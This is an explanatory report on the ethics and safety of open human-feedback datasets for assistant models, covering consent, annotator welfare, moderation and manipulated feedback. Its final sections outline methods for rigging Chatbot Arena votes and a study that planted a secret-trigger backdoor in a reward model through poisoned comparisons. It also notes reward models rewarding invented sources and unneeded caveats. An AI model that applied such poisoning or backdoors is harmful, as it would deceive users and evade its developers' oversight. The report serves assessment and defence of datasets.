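# Open human-feedback datasets for training assistant language models: ethical risks, screening and safety assessment

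## What these datasets contain and whom they can harm

An open human-feedback dataset is a published collection of conversations with AI assistants that people wrote, rated or ranked, or that a chatbot service logged from real use. Developers use these datasets to train language models to answer requests instead of just continuing a text. Researchers study them to learn what people ask for and which answers they like. The datasets described here range from about eight thousand conversations to a million or more. Much of the text is exactly what people typed, including requests for code and cover letters, but also phone numbers, sexual stories, insults and attempts to get help with crimes.

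In this report, a contributor is a person whose messages are in the dataset, whether a volunteer, a paid worker or a chatbot user. An annotator is a person who labels, rates or ranks messages. One person is often both.

### From a message to a training signal

A language model first learns from a huge body of general text, which teaches it to predict the next word but not particularly to be helpful. Developers then usually train it to be an assistant in three stages, a method that *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) credits to the team behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write example replies and developers train the model to imitate them. In the second, people compare several replies to the same message, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly people would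 rate a reply. In the third, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to score higher.

In an invented example, Marta asks a free chatbot for a firm letter to her landlord, who has kept her deposit. She includes his name and street. The site shows her two replies. Reply A is a polite letter with a deadline, and reply B threatens to tell the landlord's employer about his drinking. Marta picks A. The site now holds a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred.

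A developer can use that record at every stage. For supervised fine-tuning, the developer throws away B and trains the model to produce A when it reads Marta's message. For the reward model, both replies matter. Suppose the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference, Δ, is 0.8, and the implied probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69.

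Marta preferred A, so training widens the gap a little. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice. Here the penalty is about 0.37. If Marta had picked B, by mistake or out of mischief, it would have been about 1.17 and the correction would have been larger. A label that contradicts the model's prediction changes the model more than one that confirms it, which is one reason even a few bad labels matter. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to visitors' votes to rank chatbots.

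For RLHF, the developer drops both replies and keeps Marta's message as a prompt. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built their prompt set this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The assistant writes a new letter to the landlord and the reward model scores it, without further input from Marta. Her one click now affects how the assistant treats strangers with different problems, and the landlord's name has passed through all three stages.

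A preference label leaves out much of the annotator's judgment. It does not record why Marta chose A; she may have just liked the shorter letter. Bai and colleagues let annotators say how strongly they preferred a reply, then dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

### Five ways of collecting

More than 13,500 volunteers built OpenAssistant Conversations through a website. They wrote the user's messages and nearly all of the assistant's replies. Several people could answer the same message, so each opening prompt could grow into a tree of conversations. Other volunteers ranked the answers. Volunteers also labelled messages for spam, hate speech, sexual content and personal information.

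**Paid workers.** The AI company Anthropic recruited US-based workers through two online job marketplaces, Mechanical Turk and Upwork, for its Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. For one half, workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For the other half, they did red-teaming, which means trying to draw harmful output from a model to find its weaknesses, and chose the *more harmful* reply. Developers therefore have to reverse those choices before training a reward model to favour harmless answers. These conversations also continue from the worse reply. Bai and colleagues came to regret this because they believe it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue from the better reply. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released a further 38,961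 red-team conversations, each with the attacker's rating of how well the attack worked.

**Logs.** *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading chat models. Anyone who agreed to the collection and release of their chats could use the models for free, without an account. *LMSYS-CHAT-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset from a similar free website with 25 models. Neither dataset contains human preference labels, so neither can train a reward model without further work. Both can be used for supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained a small assistant on raw WildChat logs, and it slightly outscored other open models of its size on a standard test.

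**Visitors' votes.** On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Many of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from the same site, but that dataset doesn't include the votes.

**Samples chosen for diversity.** Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, often about values or controversies, and to score each reply on a sliding scale. Every score links to a profile of the person who gave it. Community Alignment, from Meta, recruited annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its designers, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that a varied crowd cannot express varied preferences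 if all the replies on offer are alike, a problem the other projects mostly overlooked. When they drew four replies from a model in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values, such as religious ones. Asking the model for four replies representing diverse values raised the share to 60%.

| Dataset | Size | Contributors | Languages | Type of label | Figures from |
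|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Conversations | 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees | over 13,500 volunteers | 35 | rankings of replies; ratings of quality and content | Kilcher and colleagues |
| Anthropic HH | 169,352 comparisons, plus 38,961 red-team conversations | 324 paid workers for the red-team conversations; total unclear | English | more helpful or more harmful of two replies; rating of attack success | Zhang and colleagues; Ganguli and colleagues |
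| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations | 204,736 IP addresses | 68 | no human preference labels | Zhao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | 210,479 IP addresses | 154 | no human preference labels; automatic moderation scores | Zheng and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | 33,000 conversations in an early release; 243,329 votes on the platform by January 2024 | 13,383 users; 90,051 users | 96; 149 | vote between two replies | Zheng and colleagues; Chiang and colleagues |
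| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored replies | 1,500 paid participants | almost all English | score from 1 to 100, linked to a personal profile | Kirk and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 paid annotators | 5 | best of four replies, with written reasons for 44% | Zhang and colleagues |

These numbers are not directly comparable. The number of IP addresses is not the number of users, because one person can have several addresses and a household can share one. Language counts depend on the counting rule. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues, who ignored languages with few prompts, report 65 for the same dataset. Of OpenAssistant's 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt that nobody had yet answered, and only 10,968 are complete.

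The figures for HH are the most confused. Some later papers list 338,704 conversations, which is exactly twice 169,352, so they probably counted each reply in a pair separately. The same papers list 143 users, which also looks like a misreading, because 143 is the total number of workers (115 general and 28 regular) who answered the demographic survey that Bai and colleagues report. Anthropic had 324 people on red-teaming alone. But the red-teaming was more concentrated than that headcount suggests, since Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

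### Who bears the harm

**Contributors** may be identified from the text or the data around it. WildChat includes each user's country and state, browser details and a scrambled form of the IP address, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use these to link one person's conversations. A chat that mentions a town and another that mentions an employer may each be harmless alone, but linking them can allow re-identification, which means working out who a person is from a record whose direct identifiers someone has removed. PRISM carries a related risk because its profiles cover age, ethnicity, religion and more, along with a self-written description. The dataset needs these profiles to serve its purpose, which is to let researchers study who prefers what. HH workers face less of this risk because they wrote their messages on request and Anthropic kept their demographic answers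 anonymous.

Exposure is also hard to undo. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, built a browser extension that lets people donate their chats and gives them 24 hours to delete any they regret. They warn users that after publication somebody has very likely saved an old copy. They also run a script that removes names and phone numbers, but caution that nobody should assume the result is fully anonymous.

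**Third parties** are people like Marta's landlord, who has not consented to being in the data and for whom Marta cannot consent. They are most likely to appear in logged chats. A user message in WildChat averages 296 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against 33 in OpenAssistant. Part of that difference is probably pasted material such as emails, contracts and CVs, which tend to contain a lot of other people's details. Volunteers who know they are writing for a public dataset have less reason to mention other people. Red-team data can also include third parties' details, since some attackers try to make a model reveal private facts about real people, and Ganguli and colleagues found such cases in their data.

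**Annotators** can be harmed by the material they have to read. Red-teaming exposes them to upsetting text by design, because their job is to produce it and then pick the worse of two samples. Anthropic warned its workers and let them choose their own topics, and Ganguli and colleagues report that most enjoyed the work. This is somewhat reassuring, but workers who disliked it could have stopped without ever being asked about it. OpenAssistant similarly asked volunteers to label hate speech and sexual content. With logged data, the exposure comes later, when someone has to check by hand what a toxicity classifier (a program that scores text for categories such as hate, sexual content, threats or violence) has flagged or missed.

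**Users of models trained on the data** are exposed to its mistakes. Bai and colleagues noticed that the workers on HH often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful. A reward model that learns from such choices will reward an assistant for inventing sources. It also harms users when a few dozen people supply most of the labels, because the assistant learns to behave according to those people's tastes. Any site that accepts messages or votes from anyone is open to poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately adds examples or votes so that models trained on the data behave as the attacker wants. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that scripts may have submitted in bulk. They do not suggest that this was an attack, but it shows that the site had few barriers to one.

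A publisher cannot protect these users by leaving out everything unpleasant, because a model learns what to decline from the unpleasant material. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, a model trained on both halves of HH was significantly more harmless than one trained on the helpful half alone. The model still learns this imperfectly, since HH contains few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues think this is part of the reason their models became less helpful as they became more cautious.

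**The public** can be harmed by what strangers do with the released data. Logs contain jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers its makers meant to block. These add only modest danger, as many of the jailbreaks in WildChat are exact copies of prompts already circulating online. Preference labels are a less obvious hazard. Bai and colleagues write that language models can do harm but that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". A page later, they concede that anyone who can optimise for harmlessness can "flip the sign" and get a harmful system, and they cite an early model that learned to write fluent, relentlessly negative text because of a sign error in the code. The second passage is more convincing, because swapping the two columns of a preference dataset takes no skill. However, the swap probably adds little to a determined attacker's abilities when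 2022 models wrote the replies.

### The case for publishing anyway

Advocates of open feedback point out that the leading AI companies collect most human feedback and keep it private (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, *The future of open human feedback*, 2025). Zheng and colleagues attribute this to competition, and add that most research groups cannot afford to run a free chatbot. Kilcher and colleagues see the result as a monopoly in which a handful of laboratories can study how to align models with human values, while everyone else works with text that other models generated.

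Bai and colleagues, who work at one of those companies, object that private firms decide how assistants should behave "in an opaque manner", under governance that gives power to people with a financial stake. They suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could instead build a shared dataset in which a wider set of people could have a say.

The second argument for open datasets is that outsiders can inspect and correct only what they can see. There is decent evidence that outsiders do inspect open data. Zhao and colleagues ran the same toxicity classifier over WildChat and five datasets that other groups had published. Zhang and colleagues studied PRISM, which they call the most diverse open preference dataset before their own, and showed that standard training methods could not learn some common human values from its replies. Outsiders can't run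 either test on companies' private feedback, so they don't know whether it is better or worse. The claim about correction is weaker, because a publisher can fix the next version but can't recall copies of the flawed one that people have already downloaded.

The advocates also disagree, implicitly, about which data to open. Companies often cite their users' privacy as a reason for secrecy, and Bai and colleagues answer that developers should collect alignment data separately from commercial data and share it. That favours data from volunteers and paid workers. Zhao and colleagues in effect reply that such data differ from what people really ask, and that only logs show the difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, a permanent pool that users of many specialised models keep adding to, modelled on open-source software and citizen science. If such a pool is built,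 screening will have to become routine, since every new batch can include details about more third parties, such as a user's landlord.

Someone who prepares a release, or has to judge one, therefore faces these questions:

- Did contributors understand that strangers would read their words and train models on them, and what did the project do for annotators who had to read the worst of it?
- Who removed spam, abuse and manipulated votes, and what got past them?
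- How much of the harmful text did the automatic classifiers find, and how much harmless text did they flag?
- With names and numbers gone, can someone still work out who wrote a conversation or whom it concerns?
- Whose preferences do the labels record?
- Which replies do those labels favour in practice: honest ones, long ones, or refusals, in which the assistant declines the request?
- Does a model become less safe after training on the data?
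- Which parts should everyone be able to download, which parts call for a gated release, open only to people who identify themselves or accept stated conditions, and which should stay unpublished?

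## Consent, instructions to contributors and the protection of annotators

Open datasets differ in what people agreed to, when they were asked, and what they could do if they changed their minds. For example, someone who used a free chatbot to write a letter to their landlord probably had to agree to something before the site let them start.

### How four projects obtained consent

OpenAssistant could get informed consent most easily, because its website existed to build a public dataset. Kilcher and colleagues state that they fully informed volunteers of this purpose. They don't report checking that volunteers understood, but few people would bring a private problem to a site where another volunteer writes the answer.

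WildChat's users came for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its operators had more to explain. Zhao and colleagues describe two consent steps. The first screen said the operators might collect the user's messages, the model's replies, and technical details of the device and connection. It said they might use the data for purposes including research, product development and publication, and could keep it for as long as necessary. A pop-up then asked the user to agree specifically to publication and sharing before the chat opened. The second step is easy to add and useful, because a short sentence about publication is harder to miss on its own than inside a long agreement. But the choice still wasn't entirely free, because GPT-4 normally cost money at the time, and people who couldn't pay had to give up their chats to use it.

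The only consent step for LMSYS-Chat-1M was accepting the site's terms of use, which Zheng and colleagues treat as permission to release visitors' conversations. A visitor who accepted the terms without reading them, as many people do, could have used the site for months without learning that strangers might read the chats.

The ShareLM plugin gives people the most control. After a user accepts the terms, a banner at the top of each supported chat page shows that the plugin is recording and offers a button to stop it. The chats stay on the user's own computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete them. The plugin then contributes any recorded chats that the user hasn't deleted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose this default so that users wouldn't have to press a button for every conversation. When they asked ten people to try the plugin, only half reported using its window to rate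 or delete any chats. Those people knew they were testing it, so ordinary users probably check less often.

### What the consent covered

Contributors who consent before a conversation begins don't yet know everything they will write in it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as searching a housing contract. They planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the documents and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. Eight students shared most of these details and showed no sign of thinking about privacy. One removed a few details but later gave up, and the tenth hardly used the chatbot. In a second session, an on-screen panel interrupted messages containing such details and gave students the option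 to disguise them. Eight students then disguised at least some, but only one looked for details that the panel had missed.

The study is small, and the documents weren't the students' own. The panel also always came second, so practice may explain part of the change. Still, computer science students should be better at this than most people. A project that wants contributors to understand what they are giving away probably has to remind them when they paste it. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues describe such a reminder. ShareLM's banner comes closer, but it only tells users that recording is on and doesn't warn them when they paste personal information, such as someone's phone number.

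Consent also has to cover later uses. WildChat's agreement was so broad that almost any use fits it. Anthropic's red-team project, by contrast, released more than it had told some of its workers it would. Ganguli and colleagues told the workers who reviewed finished attacks that the company might release aggregate statistics, but the public dataset also includes the topic tags that reviewers gave to individual conversations in a random sample of 1,000. This probably harmed nobody, since the documentation lists no field linking a tag to a reviewer, but a less careful team could make the same mistake with more sensitive data.

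Copying conversations into another dataset takes them further from what contributors agreed to. The ShareLM collection combines chats from its own plugin with WildChat, HH, PRISM and several other datasets, for a total of more than 2.3 million conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept no responsibility for the datasets that others collected, and ask users of the collection to check each licence. WildChat users agreed to share their conversations, but they are unlikely to know about this copy or whom to ask about it.

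Most of the projects handle withdrawal badly. Ganguli and colleagues documented their dataset with a standard questionnaire, which includes a question about whether contributors could revoke their consent. They answered that workers could contact the team by email or Slack, a workplace chat service, but did not promise to grant such requests. WildChat users have no accounts, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that some people's IP addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, so a user who wants a chat removed would struggle to prove they wrote it. OpenAssistant's moderators could delete a message, but the project kept it in the database and only left it out of the training data. ShareLM users can request removal later by quoting a random user ID. Since downloaded copies persist, being able to delete data before release is much more useful than a contact form afterwards.

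None of the four projects describes an age check in its account of data collection. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M required no registration, so their operators could not tell a 13-year-old from an adult, and ShareLM's form makes age optional. An age limit in the terms would still depend on the child's honesty. Verifying age would mean collecting identity details from everyone, which would reduce adults' privacy. A publisher can at least search the logs for users who mention a child's age or a school year, and drop those conversations.

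People like Marta's landlord, who are mentioned in a conversation but take no part in it, never see a consent screen. At this stage, their only protection is an instruction to contributors to leave other people out. OpenAssistant told volunteers not to put third parties' private details in the assistant's replies. Anthropic's warning to red-teamers about personal details covered only their own. Contributors' goodwill is also an unreliable safeguard. One student in the study by Nezhad and colleagues admitted to being more careful with their own details than with other people's, and added that this was "not good". ShareLM has a form for reporting someone else's conversation if it breaks the rules, but the form is inside the plugin, so the landlord would have to find out about the chat and then install the software that collected it.

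### What written instructions do to the data

OpenAssistant and HH took nearly opposite approaches to instructions. Kilcher and colleagues publish several pages of guidelines. Volunteers playing the user were not to write anything illegal in Germany, the UK, the US or their own country, try to override the assistant's purpose, or make requests it could only refuse. Volunteers playing the assistant were not to encourage violence. If they had reason to suspect that someone intended self-harm, they were also not to give information that could be used for it.

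These guidelines take little effort to apply and keep some harmful text from reaching moderators, but they also exclude attacks that could teach a model what to decline. Kilcher and colleagues concede that their models may behave unsafely and are probably vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a model reads. They recommend the models for academic research only. The guidelines may have contributed to these weaknesses, but nobody has shown that they caused them.

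The hate speech label refers to groups that the law protects in Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country. A volunteer in Brazil would therefore need to know the law of four countries, and two volunteers in different countries could follow the guidelines correctly but label the same message differently.

For risky but legal questions, OpenAssistant preferred warnings to refusals. Kilcher and colleagues borrowed the idea from informed consent, in which a person hears the risks and then decides. If a user asks about a medicine, for instance, the assistant should explain the dangers, mention that a language model can be wrong, and advise the user not to act without a professional's opinion. It should still answer the question unless doing so would break a rule. The argument for this is that most people who ask about medicines, law or chemistry have ordinary reasons, and a blanket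 refusal fails all of them. However, a warning doesn't stop someone who means harm, or correct a wrong dose written by a volunteer with no medical training.

Under the guidelines, volunteers also had to penalise replies without adequate warnings when ranking them. A reward model trained on such rankings may learn to score caveats highly even where nobody needs one. Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the data followed the guidelines very consistently, though they give no figure. If so, whoever drafts the guidelines strongly influences how the assistant behaves.

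The HH project mostly left workers to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. Bai and colleagues did this mainly because they wanted to test a training method, not prescribe values, and because they expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that, for the same money, a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller, thoroughly checked one. Ganguli and colleagues let each worker decide what counted as harmful because they considered harm subjective.

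Leaving harm undefined was a reasonable choice for an experiment. It is less suitable for a dataset that people outside the project will reuse, because they can't tell what a label means, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The choice also wasn't neutral, because in practice the most prolific workers decided what counted as harm.

Even short instructions leave gaps in the data. Ganguli and colleagues gave red-teamers a brief list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per attack. Nobody asked the models for malicious code, although their training data included code. The researchers had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, but they think they might have received such attacks if they had mentioned them. The dataset also lacks attacks in which the user asks the model to play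 a malevolent character, a type that staff found on their own.

Pay also affected the content. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a given letter for a given group, changing only the letter and the group. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish more tasks in less time. Buyers who pay per task can expect similar repetition.

Detailed rules suit data that will teach a model how to answer, and looser rules suit data for studying attacks. In both cases, users of the dataset need the exact wording that contributors saw. Kilcher and colleagues print the guidelines as they stood at the time of writing, so earlier volunteers may have worked from a different version.

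### The people who read harmful text

Anthropic documented its safeguards for annotators in unusual detail. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had protected workers exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. They warned red-teamers about harmful content, let them choose their own topics, and suggested breaks, time limits and alternating with milder tasks. Bai and colleagues also frequently invited workers to switch from red-teaming to the helpfulness task.

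The workers who later reviewed 1,000 of the attacks got more protection, because they were reading abuse written by others. They could preview each conversation and skip it without losing pay, since they earned at least $20 an hour. They also shared a Slack channel with the researchers, who were in touch daily.

Most red-teamers were paid on worse terms. The 307 recruited through Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to $15 to $19 an hour, at or just above California's minimum wage of $15. The professionals they interviewed had recommended paying for time, since quotas add to the stress of the material. Anthropic followed that advice for the reviewers, but Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the set, so they earned nothing during breaks such as the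 walks between sessions that the researchers suggested.

Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to rate ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very") to find out how the work affected them. The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". These averages are encouraging, but they come from only 49 responses by 15 people, all of whom had hourly pay and daily support. The researchers meant to repeat the survey after every ten tasks, but they sent it by hand and the answers came in sporadically, so we can't tell from the averages whether anyone felt worse over time. The paper gives no comparable figures for the red-teamers on Mechanical Turk. Even so, the dataset's documentation uses the reviewers' survey as its assessment of the impact on the people who *created* the data.

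OpenAssistant's moderators were unpaid volunteers. They received the messages that other volunteers had labelled as breaking the guidelines, so a small group read much of the worst material. A "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they had received, helped moderators find offenders faster and presumably increased the moderators' exposure to such material. Kilcher and colleagues describe no warnings, limits or support for moderators. In a survey of 270 contributors, over 95% were glad to have taken part. But the organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, where people who had quit in disgust were unlikely to see the survey, and the satisfaction questions didn't ask about distress.

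Projects that buy their labels may not know how the workers are treated. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, Nathan Lambert describes his work on open RLHF at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. His team wanted to collect and share data like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and knew they would not be able to fully see or control the workers' pay and conditions. Lambert admits that this "did not lead the conversation", because the demand for an open equivalent of ChatGPT was so strong. As damage control, they paid extra for labellers in the United States.

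That measure is weaker than it looks, because a worker's country is a poor guide to what the vendor passes on to that worker or what the worker has to read. It also narrows the range of people whose preferences the data records. Lambert's team also spent many hours negotiating for permission to publish data they had paid for, and legal obstacles delayed or stopped some releases. Bringing the work in-house would probably have helped with both problems, but Lambert doubts that the team had the time and money. This is one person's recollection, but he had little reason to invent failings in his own team. His company was known for taking ethics seriously, so other buyers have probably asked no more questions than he did.

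### A checklist for consent and instructions

- Did contributors agree to publication in a separate step? LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on its terms of use, which visitors could accept unread.
- Did anything remind them while they were typing? Without a reminder, eight of ten students shared private details with no sign of concern.
- Does the release stay within what people were told? Anthropic's reviewers heard about aggregate statistics, and the company published their individual tags.
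- Could contributors delete their messages before release? WildChat's users would struggle even to prove which chats were theirs.
- What did the project do about children and people mentioned in the chats? An optional age field and a warning about one's own details protect neither.
- Did the project publish the exact instructions, with dates? Without them, nobody can tell what "harmful" meant or why the data contains no attacks involving code.
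- Could the people who read the worst material skip it without losing pay? Anthropic's reviewers could, but its Mechanical Turk workers earned money only for finished sets.
- Whom did the well-being survey cover? Anthropic's figures come from its 15 best-supported workers.
- If a vendor supplied the workers, what does the publisher know about their pay and conditions? Lambert's team bought the data without full answers.

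## Moderating contributions and catching manipulated feedback

Clear instructions only help contributors who want to follow them. A project that lets strangers write, label and vote will receive spam, abuse and, if anyone cares enough about the result, sabotage. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers to catch these, and Kilcher and colleagues describe the process in enough detail to trace a message through it.

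### One message's path through OpenAssistant

When a volunteer writes an opening prompt, three others review it before anyone answers. They mark whether it is spam, rate its quality, and tag any breach of the guidelines, such as hate speech or personal information. The acceptance threshold is 0.6, which presumably means that two of the three must approve. The site drops prompts that fall short. This review deserves the most care because several dozen later tasks can depend on one prompt. Accepted prompts enter a lottery because they arrive faster than volunteers can answer them.

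If the prompt is selected, volunteers write up to two assistant replies, then a user follow-up to each, and so on until the tree has about nine messages. Three people review each new message, and three people rank competing replies. Kilcher and colleagues list these as the settings when they wrote their paper. The settings changed during the project, so some trees were handled differently.

One reply might advise the tenant to post the landlord's home address online. If a reviewer tags that reply as a breach of the guidelines, it goes to a human moderator, who can delete it. The site deletes it automatically if several reviewers call it spam or it collects more than four red flags. Anyone can also report it to the moderators, on the site or through the project's chat server. The site also halts the tree when more than 25 people decline to answer a message.

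Deleting a reply also removes every message below it from the dataset, including any sensible follow-up questions and good answers. This is necessary because the later messages make no sense alone, but one bad reply can waste several volunteers' work.

Volunteers earn points for each task and compete on public leaderboards. The site holds back many of the points until other people have judged the contribution, and it deducts points for spam and down-votes. Moderators can delete everything a user has written, and they use the Trollboard, a list of the most-reported users, to decide where to look first. However, a hostile group could push an honest volunteer up that list, so moderators have to read the messages before they act on the ranking.

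The settings also leave a gap in the review of users' follow-up messages. Reviewers had to complete the full set of labels for every opening prompt and assistant reply, but for only one in ten follow-ups. For the rest, they had to complete only a smaller mandatory set. Follow-ups are a likely place for personal details, because users explain their situation there.

### Text pasted from ChatGPT

ChatGPT was already popular when OpenAssistant collected its data, and contributors could easily earn points by pasting in ChatGPT's answers. A progress bar that rewarded longer messages probably made this more tempting. The guidelines prohibited it, and moderators banned users they caught and deleted their contributions. The project also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", and volunteers could vote down generic replies.

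Kilcher and colleagues concede that these measures can't remove all such text. A phrase search mainly catches people who didn't read what they pasted. It may also flag honest volunteers, whose replies on risky topics had to include a similar warning.

The dataset includes 8,576 messages declared as synthetic, which a developer can leave out. Undeclared machine text is worse, because it adds another model's errors and habits to what is supposed to be human judgment. A project starting now would need better evidence of machine text than stock phrases. It could look for long replies that arrive faster than anyone could type them, though this would miss someone who takes time to paste and edit an answer.

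### Did the moderation work?

To find out, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, over 3,422 deleted and 71,359 retained messages in five languages. They left out unfinished trees, whose messages moderators might still remove. The averages were:

| Detoxify category | Deleted messages | Retained messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 4.7 |
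| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 4.0 |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 2.9 |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% | 7.9 |

Deleted messages scored higher in every category, and Kilcher and colleagues conclude that the moderation was effective. The scores do show that moderators removed toxic messages at a higher rate than others, but this could be true even if they missed most of the toxic messages.

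The average Detoxify scores can't show whether moderators missed most of the toxic messages. If Detoxify had scored every toxic message at 100% and every other message at zero, the averages would imply about 158 toxic messages among those deleted and 705 among those retained, so moderators would have missed more than four in five. But real scores are less clear-cut, and most of that 705 may come from tiny scores on tens of thousands of harmless messages.

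Toxicity scores alone also can't show whether the deletions were right. The deleted messages averaged under 5% for toxicity, so most were probably not toxic. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that moderators removed some for factual errors or poor grammar, and others only because they were below a deleted message. They sensibly infer that toxicity scores alone aren't enough to identify which messages are unfit for the dataset.

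A better test would be to give 300 randomly chosen retained messages to people who hadn't moderated them, which would take a few days of reading. If they found nothing harmful, the true share would probably be below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is then roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Up to about 700 of the 71,359 messages could still be harmful, so more assurance would require a larger sample. A second sample, of deleted messages, would show how often moderators deleted something wrongly. Outsiders can do part of this because OpenAssistant published the messages it filtered out as spam in a separate file.

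### Who would manipulate the data, and why

Ordinary moderation works best against trolls, whose messages are obviously bad. People who stand to gain from manipulating feedback have a reason to make their messages look normal. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that a high place on a public leaderboard brings a model users, publicity and funding. Someone who wants a model to spread a falsehood or obey harmful requests may instead try to poison its training data.

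Open collection makes it easier to submit harmful contributions and manipulate feedback, because few projects check who their contributors are. Companies that train models on their own users' feedback have a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "love" reactions from Meta AI chatbot users. Only about one reply in a thousand gets such a reaction, so someone who loves every reply has the influence of about a thousand typical users. The researchers did no major filtering and kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing their own biases. They also trained a separate reward model for safety, which should limit the damage.

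### Rigged votes

Models on Chatbot Arena are anonymous, so anyone trying to rig the votes must first guess which model wrote each reply. Anonymity is weak protection, because models have recognisable styles. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified the right model out of 25 almost 80% of the time.

The obvious way to rig the rankings is to wait for a favoured model to appear and vote for it. With over 190 models on the site, each one appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, and gaining a single place could take more than 10,000 votes. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, Min and colleagues found a method that needs fewer votes. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the favoured one, for instance by lowering the score of a rival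 just above it. A simulated rigger who used every vote this way could gain places with hundreds of votes. With 20,000 votes and perfect knowledge of the models' names, this method gained about ten places, compared with four for the obvious one.

Fleisig and colleagues ran similar simulations on a public set of about 100,000 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Rigging under 2% of the votes raised many models by two or three places. The number of rigged votes a model needs depends heavily on its neighbours in the ranking. A model just below a tight cluster moves up easily, while the top places take more votes. *InterPol* (2026) estimates that moving a fifth-ranked model to first takes 22,200 interactions. The number of votes needed also grows roughly in proportion to the total, so LMArena's main text leaderboard, with over five million votes, is harder to rig than its smaller ones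 for code or search.

People can rig a model ranking even with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues moved models up by as many as 15 places just by adding honest votes on prompts that suited those models, such as prompts in a language the model handles unusually well. Developers can also distort the ranking by submitting near-copies of other models.

Neither group tried any of this on the live site, so we can't tell from their results how often it happens. The results still matter to anyone who publishes votes as training data. Someone rigging votes often has to choose the worse of two replies from unrelated models, and each of those votes is a wrong preference label. If a scattered 2% of the labels were wrong, a reward model would probably be little affected, since honest annotators disagree far more often than that. Honest votes on skewed prompts give correct labels, but the dataset over-represents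 whatever the favoured model does well. Fleisig and colleagues warn that anyone who reuses the prompts to test new models will get the same bias in their tests.

### Poisoned training data

A small number of poisoned labels is more dangerous than the same number of random errors because poisoners coordinate their labels towards one goal. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, ran an early test on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH dataset. They altered some comparisons so that the reward model would learn to prefer harmful replies whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. Altering 212 comparisons (0.5%) cut the reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer reply from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Without the word, the reward model performed normally.

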